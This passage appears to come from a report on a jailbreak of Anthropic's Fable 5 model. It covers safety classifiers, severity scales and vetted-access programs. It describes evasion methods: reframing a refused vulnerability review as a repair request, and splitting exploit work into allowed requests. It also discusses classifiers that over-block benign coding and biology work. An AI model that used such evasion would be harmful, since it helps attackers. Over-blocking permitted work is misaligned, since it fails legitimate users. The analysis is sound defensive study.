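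Anthropic then attempted a fix, and the results showed that Moussouris was partly right. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, so stopping it was possible. But Anthropic says the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the kind of damage she predicted.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A user who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get similar help from a weaker model. This makes little difference for easy flaws, but it could keep the user from applying Fable 5's greater ability to harder ones, which was the officials' main concern.

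Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who is now chief product officer at the security company Corridor, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that a user could not give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, but he does not seem to have read Amazon's report.

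He organized the open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It had more than 40 signatures on the evening of June 14, about 100 the next day and nearly 150 soon after. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and security staff from Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that other models could do the same.

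The signatories also made a broader claim that is harder to defend. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Yet in the ExploitBench results, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the public models at turning browser flaws into attacks, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. The signatories' point about the code in Amazon's report could be correct even if the broader claim is wrong, because an unusually capable model can still produce ordinary output.

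### Four questions about the report

The parties often failed to address each other's claims because they treated four questions as one. An official who said the researchers had broken through a safeguard seemed to be saying the model was too dangerous to sell, and a security specialist who thought the order was a mistake seemed obliged to deny that anything had gone wrong. The table gives each side's answers to the four questions, as far as public statements show them.

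| Question | Officials | Anthropic | Moussouris | Stamos and the open letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers bypass a safeguard? | Yes | Yes, a narrow one | No, they made defensive requests | Yes, but it only enabled code review |
| Was the output offensive? | Yes, it posed a national security threat | No, it was routine defensive work | No | No |
| Did it add uplift? | Yes, by reaching Mythos's abilities | No, weaker models could do the same | No, other models have almost all the same abilities | No, the finding was not unique to Fable 5 |
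| Did it justify a recall? | Yes, until Anthropic fixed the problem | No | No | No |

The evidence for a bypass is strong, because Fable 5 refused to review the code for flaws and then revealed them when the researchers changed the request. Moussouris disagrees because she is considering what a safeguard ought to block, while Anthropic and the officials are considering what this one was supposed to block. Bruce Schneier, another prominent security specialist, wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that users had got past the restriction within days, although he may have been referring to the hacker's claim instead of Amazon's.

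The repairs in the output and the tests that checked them were defensive, though an attacker could learn from both. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Stamos himself says that a proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for breaking into a system, and that security teams use it to learn how to protect the same system. The researchers ran their tests on code they had chosen for the purpose and attacked nobody, so calling the output offensive means predicting what someone else would do with it.

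Whether a model gives uplift depends on what the user could already do. If an attacker can get the same demonstration from Haiku 4.5, Fable 5 adds nothing by providing it. On the current evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, the output in the report gave no uplift. It is still unclear whether the technique could have given uplift on harder code.

Recalling the model is only one of several possible remedies, even for a jailbreak with real uplift. CNAS lists options including patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities and cutting off public access. It recommends that the government choose based on how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people can use it. The Amazon technique would score low on danger if Anthropic's tests are right. It would score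 higher on the number of people who could use it, since asking for a repair required no special skill, although turning the answers into test scripts took more work.

The officials say they ordered the restriction only after Anthropic refused a milder remedy. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. If that account is accurate, the order was meant to force a repair, which is easier to justify than a judgment that Fable 5 should never have been on sale.

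A way around Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5. The organizations approved to use Mythos 5 already had it without the cyber safeguards, so the workaround gave them nothing new. Officials needed another reason to restrict Mythos 5, such as their suspicions about who had received an earlier version of it.

Anthropic accepts that the researchers bypassed a safeguard but answers no to the other three questions, and these positions are consistent. A pharmacist who finds a broken lock on a cupboard of bandages has a real security problem, but no dangerous drugs have gone missing and the pharmacy doesn't need to close. One can also support recalls in principle and oppose this one. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, but that the government must base them on a transparent process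 with clear rules and consistent standards.

### Whether a small bypass points to a larger one

An official would want to know whether the same safeguards are all that block more dangerous tasks. If Amazon's researchers could get past them for a simple task within days, a determined attacker might get past them for a dangerous one. This is the best argument for the order, because it does not depend on showing that the output in the report was harmful.

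A small bypass is weaker evidence of a serious hole in a model's safeguards if small bypasses are also common in models without one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hole, and researchers find a small bypass in the first week for 95% of models with a serious hole and 80% of models without one. Finding a small bypass should then raise the official's estimate only to about 23%, because researchers would probably have found one anyway. If they found small bypasses for only 20% of models without a serious hole, the same discovery should raise the estimate to about 54%. The two sides therefore needed to establish how often researchers find small bypasses in models with and without serious holes.

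Small bypasses appear to be very common. Anthropic said at launch that it did not expect Fable 5 to resist every jailbreak, and CNAS considers such weaknesses fundamental to machine learning. Testers had already found some before the model's release. According to SC Media, participants in a public reward program made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, both of them simple and useful for defense as well as attack. A discovery like Amazon's was therefore to be expected even if the safeguards were working roughly as Anthropic had described.

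The same tests found no universal jailbreak. A private reward program with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks at all. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known techniques on the final version of Fable 5, using single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defenses. The model did not comply with any of the requests. If it were easy to expand a small bypass into a large one, some of these testers would probably have done it.

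But 100,000 failed attempts cannot rule out a universal jailbreak for a product that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. By a standard statistical rule, no successes in 100,000 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million more attempts could produce around 30 successes. The true risk could be higher, because real attempts are not independent, as attackers learn from their failures and share what works. It could also be much lower, because most users never try to break the safeguards.

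AISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards support the officials better than Amazon's report does, because they directly show skilled testers turning a limited bypass into a more useful one. CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card (its technical report on the model), reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still says that no tester found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considers AISI's method too limited to count. CNAS does not say which tasks the method unlocked.

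AISI had also shown that a skilled team can quickly break a competitor's safeguards. In February 2026, it published an automated method for improving an attack using only the model's responses. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 still stayed on the market, which fits the officials' view that only models at Mythos's level were dangerous enough to restrict.

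AISI's result for Fable 5 does not explain the timing of the order, however. Anthropic had reported the result in the system card, and officials do not seem to have cited it when explaining their decision. If they had considered it serious enough to keep Fable 5 off the market, they could have objected before Amazon contacted them.

A narrow jailbreak can also be serious, even when there is no universal one. A technique that worked only once could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model if it revealed an unknown flaw in software used by most of the world's banks. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by allowing a single sufficiently dangerous result to raise a narrow technique's rating. No such result has emerged from Amazon's report, and the flaws it is known to include were all already public.

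Later evidence has been reassuring so far, though it comes from Anthropic, which sells the models. At the end of June, the company said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although expert testers were still looking. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the model's successor, Fable 5.1. An attacker with a working universal jailbreak would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

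## Separating requests with safety classifiers

Amazon's researchers bypassed a safety classifier, the main filter between Fable 5's users and the hacking capabilities the model shares with Mythos 5.

### How the filter works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, describes a two-stage filter. A small detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model reads the exchange, and both results determine whether the system blocks the exchange. A request for a cake recipe would normally pass the probe without being sent to the second model.

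This arrangement probably saves money, since running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that a version Anthropic published in early 2025 cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests, but raised computing costs by nearly 24%. OpenAI is working on a similar idea. Kumari's *Explained* describes classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and can interrupt an answer.

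Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and on attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these allow large-scale abuse.

In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as the weaker Opus 4.8, because the classifiers triggered consistently and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same underlying model wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts, although the testers had left out the browser's process sandbox. In cybersecurity, then, the classifiers account for most of the difference between the public model and the unrestricted one.

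### What Fable 5 may answer

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, it sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, even though an ambiguous one, such as a search for vulnerabilities, could well come from a defender. In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list with four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
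|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving between machines in a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
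| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code, repairing identified flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The categories depend on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders, so a prohibited activity can still have legitimate uses. For example, professional testers regularly practice evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits it because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

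Vulnerability finding is the hardest activity to sort because its category depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. A user who uploads a file and asks for its flaws writes the same request whether the file contains the photo viewer's missing length check or a mistake that experts have overlooked for decades. The classifiers can also check the model's answer, but the answer alone does not show which other models could have produced it. The category can also change over time, since a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in July might be within reach of several models by December.

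The other large developers have also published policies on cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Google, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks require additional safeguards for models that reach set capability thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is an example. The thresholds determine which models need a filter, while Anthropic's categories determine what the filter should block, so two companies could agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether it should write a proof of concept.

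### The cost of a safety margin

No classifier separates these categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. As a result, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets just past the classifier reaches a task that is probably harmless.

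Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. The company admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media.

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of a larger margin. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and its developer can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
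|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests blocked | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of benign requests blocked | 5% | 10% |
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 999 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Benign requests blocked | 49,950 | 99,900 |

The stricter setting blocks 9 more malicious requests than the looser one, but also 49,950 more benign requests, or 5,550 for each additional malicious one. Even with the looser setting, only about one in 51 blocked requests is malicious, because benign requests are far more common.

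The stricter setting could still be the right choice if one of the nine malicious users would otherwise have broken into a bank's payment system. But if all nine could have got the same help from another model, the developer has annoyed thousands of people without preventing any harm. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens after a block. A programmer with a simple bug may not notice the switch to Opus 4.8, but one with a difficult bug may lose an afternoon.

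The result also depends on the share of malicious requests. If 10,000 of the million were malicious, the stricter setting would block 90 more of them, along with 550 more benign requests for each one. The real share is hard to measure because malicious users try to look like ordinary ones.

Attackers can also try again. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past a filter that blocks 99% of them, and about a 10% chance if the filter blocks 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that fails once will often fail again. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, so a long series of blocked requests may expose the attacker.

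One tool for that later review has been running since June. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how Claude assesses each conversation just after answering, without showing the user the result. On Fable 5, this check caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% does not account for any harmful conversations that classifier missed. Because the check blocks nothing, its mistakes do not interrupt anyone's work.

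### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one.

If Fable 5 refused to review the photo viewer's code but revealed the missing length check when the user asked for a repair, that would be a minor jailbreak. A technique that made the model write a working exploit for the viewer but failed on other harmful tasks would be a narrow, harmful jailbreak. If the same technique also produced ransomware and a way to avoid the insurer's alarms, it would be universal.

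At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported Fable 5 jailbreak minor. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak Amazon reported was "minor" at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics. If the single demonstration in Amazon's report counts as an exploit, the technique would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and the "minor" label would be wrong.

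### The classifier added in June

Anthropic says the classifier it added before Fable 5's return blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Unlike the 99% in the invented example, this 99% is the block rate for one known technique, not for all malicious requests. It does not show how the classifier would handle a new wording that someone devised after reading about the old one. It also does not account for false alarms, so a filter that blocked every request would score 100%. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many more false alarms the new classifier causes in routine coding.

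Anthropic says CAISI thinks highly of the safeguards from both before and after the change. If so, CAISI's praise extends to the version that Amazon's researchers had already bypassed. Its opinion may be good evidence that serious jailbreaks are difficult, but it does not show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

The cost of a successful attack would be a more useful measure than the block rate for one technique, because a determined attacker can get around a filter with a high block rate if each new attempt is cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

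Users complained about the stricter filter within days of Fable 5's return. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says some users reported tighter limits on coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic replied on X that it would try to better separate misuse from legitimate requests in the coming weeks.

Katie Moussouris, who had predicted this, argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense. Her most striking example involved a different classifier, a bioweapons filter that reacted to bee flatulence. These complaints are consistent with Anthropic's admission that false alarms had increased, but they do not show how often the new cyber classifier blocks defenders.

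### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when it announced Fable 5's return, and said it was drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the proposal was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

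The July draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A rater adds up scores on four measures. Based on the public evidence, the Amazon finding would score roughly as follows.

| Measure | What raises the score | Amazon finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
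| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | None shown | The flaws were known or planted, and Anthropic says every weaker model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and tasks | Low to medium | It worked on several programs, but almost entirely for finding and repairing flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | A user needs less skill and effort to produce a working attack | Medium | Asking for a repair is easy, but the researchers had to turn the answers into test scripts by hand |
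| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Low at first, high after the press coverage | Amazon reported it privately, but news articles later described the prompt |

Under the draft rules, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the finding would be CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

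Officials could reasonably object to the score of zero, because it doesn't account for what the technique might do on harder code. If the technique could have produced findings that only Mythos 5 can match, its capability gain would be high, and the simplicity of the prompt would raise the rating further. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, but it would have focused both sides on whether the technique could produce such findings.

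A rater may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The rater may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris's view that the behavior could not really be fixed would have supported a higher rating if Anthropic had not built a classifier against it within weeks.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar". Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum also uses four measures: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

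On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets the highest score for capability gain, three, if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. That definition fits the officials' concern well. For Fable 5, the comparison is between the jailbroken model and Mythos 5. The Amazon finding would still score zero on the public evidence, because nothing in it is known to go beyond what existing models and tools can do.

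The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle such cases under their usual policies. It invited comments until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on the framework before then.

### What changed in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks requests to find them in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that an attacker is more likely to have only the compiled program, while a defender usually has the source code.

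Under this rule, Amazon's researchers would not have needed a workaround for most of their tests, because they wanted Fable 5 to find flaws in source code. The new policy also seems to allow some proofs of concept. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 24 files with known flaws. The model identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but it did not produce a working exploit. Anthropic says it permits such demonstrations. Anthropic had made much of the behavior in Amazon's report available to everyone about two months after training a classifier to block it.

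Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for flaws but still blocks exploit development. Anthropic's tests suggest why the company accepted this. On a set of open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 already allowed such searches, so blocking them in Fable 5.1 would have withheld little. The models differed much more in exploitation. Mythos 5.1 took control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

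Having the source code is only a rough sign that a user is a defender. Anyone can download open-source code, so a rule based on source access does little to stop an attacker looking for flaws in a common open-source library. A hospital engineer checking a medical device may have only the compiled program. Malware analysts also work on compiled programs, and Anthropic classes their work as benign, so the classifier has to distinguish malware analysis from a search for flaws in someone's product.

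Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. To measure this, it sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive. Because these samples came from real use, they are more informative than invented prompts. But the language model could not verify who the users were, so it may have counted a careful attacker's session as defensive.

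In the same document, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that Anthropic sent through its API. This more favorable result is less relevant because Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards that customers encounter.

Anthropic says it made a similar change in biology, updating Fable 5's classifier so that it blocks many fewer benign requests than at launch. Outside organizations have also begun to measure both kinds of mistake. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but it does not appear to focus on security work. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for Fable 5.2.

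### Intent and authorization

Attackers can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. The company sent more than 6,500 requests but found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

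In ten sessions, however, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a repair, a test for the repair or an explanation of a type of flaw. They did not show Fable 5.1 the target or tell it the overall goal. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a less capable model for the critical steps.

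Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results. If so, these sessions gave the testers little or no uplift, but Anthropic does not report running that comparison. The other outside tests were also fairly reassuring. For example, Gray Swan's attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

A classifier strict enough to catch attacks divided into separate requests would also block ordinary repairs. A request to fix the photo viewer and test the fix is benign by Anthropic's definition, but a user who plans to attack people who have not installed the update could send the same request. Checking several conversations together could reveal the plan, but an attacker can spread the requests across different accounts or companies. Etay Maor, a threat intelligence executive at Cato Networks, told SC Media that such protections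 are "speed bumps rather than barricades" because attackers with enough time and resources will keep looking for another way in.

Authorization is just as hard to establish from text. A tester working for the insurance company and a criminal after its customer database can both write that the company has permitted them to break into its network, and the criminal can attach a forged contract. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

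Anthropic accepts that legitimate and harmful uses in its high-risk category differ mainly in who does the work and whether they are authorized. Fable 5 therefore blocks penetration testing even for professionals with the owner's permission, and will do so until Anthropic has a better way to limit access to trusted users.

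## Separating users by vetting and nationality

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some customers do security work that they block for everyone else. A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish an insurance company's security tester from a criminal. With vetted access, the AI company checks who the users are and what their work is for, then loosens the safeguards for those it accepts. The government has also sorted users, by nationality in the June 12 letter and by employer two weeks later.

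### Project Glasswing

Anthropic selected the first members of Project Glasswing. Security Boulevard's *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them, and reports that Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. On June 2, Anthropic announced it was expanding access from roughly 50 organizations to 200.

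Members prompt Mythos directly, with fewer safeguards than Fable 5's customers face. Anthropic keeps its usual 30-day records of their traffic. In August, it said it was working with the US government to add members, focusing on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. It did not list those requirements.

A member can lose access without being publicly accused of misusing the model, as happened to the South Korean telecoms company that Anthropic cut off. Checking the organization's name and work had evidently not established who else might benefit from its access.

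### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing suits a few hundred large organizations. For everyone else, Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program, which began in spring 2026 as a short form for customers whose legitimate work the safeguards were blocking. At first it offered one level of access and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. The table is based on the December version of Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

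| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
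| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | The same, plus evidence of the team's record | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Maximum number of users | None by default, but individual approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

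An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs only one proof of standing, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw that has a CVE number. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

These checks are better at establishing skill and accountability than intent. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find flaws, a skill that would also be useful to a criminal. But a firm with a registered address, a reputation and named staff has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user, and is easier to investigate afterwards.

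Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass data destruction and several other activities in every tier, and its filters may block permitted work by mistake. It normally requires users to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

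The insurance company's own testing team, whose penetration tests Fable 5 blocked, can now apply for Red Team Access to a Mythos model.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

When OpenAI applied its Trusted Access for Cyber program to GPT-5.5, it described the program as an "identity and trust-based framework." Verified users received fewer refusals on security work, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version. By August, the program had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, with two levels called Blue and Red.

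Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, which covers work such as analyzing malware and checking repairs. Red covers authorized attacks and vulnerability research, and only organizations can apply. In its current guide, OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

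The levels matter most for the newest models, where Blue adds little.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
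| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same cyber safeguards on Astra as an ordinary customer. Astra's "Critical" rating gives OpenAI a reason to be stricter with it than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic instead lets approved individuals use Mythos for defensive tasks but reserves exploit development for organizations.

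After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects before OpenAI's models answer differently. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on, which keeps an employee's ordinary coding under the standard safeguards. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from approved internet addresses.

Users may work only on systems they own or are explicitly authorized to test, and they may not resell their access or pass it on. OpenAI says other safeguards still apply after approval. Its guide does not include a procedure for removing users who break the rules or for handling appeals.

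### Users chosen with the government

The June 26 letter exempted organizations listed in an annex, which changed the government's test for Mythos 5 from nationality to employer. Anthropic described the approved group as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement that Mayer Brown's lawyers quote on Mondaq. An Indian engineer at a listed organization could use the model without a license, but one doing the same job at an unlisted organization could not.

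OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on the same day was at the government's request and involved no license. Before the release, the company showed officials what the models could do and gave them its partners' names, though officials did not necessarily approve each partner. According to Axios, OpenAI said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

The June 2 executive order was meant to make this kind of cooperation routine. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer that volunteers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners it chose with officials. That period ends when the partners get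 the model, so the public may wait longer.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. The requirement is legally compatible with the order because he relied on other laws and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

A White House official said the framework was finished by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, the White House discussed the finished framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those present agreed to it.

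The White House chose not to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which makes some practical sense because a developer cannot choose the first users of a file that anyone can download. The exclusion also leaves those models out of the testing.

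Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have gone through the process or how officials choose partners.

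By December, officials were helping Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. This review resembles the order's joint selection of partners, but Anthropic does not say it follows from the framework. The review also covers continuing access to models already on sale, which goes beyond the early access described in the order.

### Nationality as a sorting rule

A nationality rule separates users by country, which may have little to do with their intentions. The table uses three invented users to compare it with rules based on employer, identity and purpose. For the letters, it shows whether export law would have required a license, ignoring Anthropic's own limits on who could use each model.

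| User | June 12 letter: nationality | June 26 letter: employer | Cyber Verification Program: identity and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer who protects an American utility's control systems | License needed | No license for Mythos 5 if the utility is in the annex | The utility can apply and add the engineer |
| An American criminal in Chicago | No license needed | No license needed | Prohibited, but might get Defense Access by lying about the work |
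| A British government team that tests its own networks | License needed | License needed, because the annex lists only US organizations | Can apply as a government team |

The nationality rule gets all three cases wrong if the purpose is to help defenders and stop attackers. It would have given the criminal access and denied it to the other two until BIS granted them a license. The employer rule can admit the engineer, but it would not stop the criminal. In practice, Anthropic would have stopped him by refusing to sell him Mythos 5.

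However, officials were also trying to stop foreign intelligence services, and nationality is more useful for that. A spy with a real job and a plausible reason to test his company's systems could pass a check on identity, employer and purpose, and his citizenship might be the only warning sign. A government can also pressure citizens abroad who applied with honest intentions by threatening their families at home.

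These arguments support extra checks on people from countries that the US government regards as hostile, but not treating a British official like a Russian one. A worldwide nationality rule makes it harder to get around the restriction through a third country, but a spy can still get past it with a stolen American identity or an American accomplice.

Export law goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, while someone who left China as a baby and never gained citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere counts as Chinese. Family and recent contacts may matter more than nationality if the concern is pressure from a foreign government, but checking them requires a background investigation, which an AI company cannot do for millions of customers.

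Anthropic now collects some of the identity documents it lacked in June, but not enough to apply a nationality rule. It accepts a driver's license, which usually does not show citizenship. When an organization applies, Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who submits the application. For Red Team Access, the employer must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic could therefore know that it was serving an approved American utility without knowing the nationality of every engineer there.

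Nationality would be easier to defend as one of several checks on users doing the most dangerous work. Specialized Access has at most 25 users per organization, so officials could investigate each one. Doing the same for users who only want to confirm a flaw in the photo viewer would take more work and prevent less harm.

### Ian Carroll and the ticketing company

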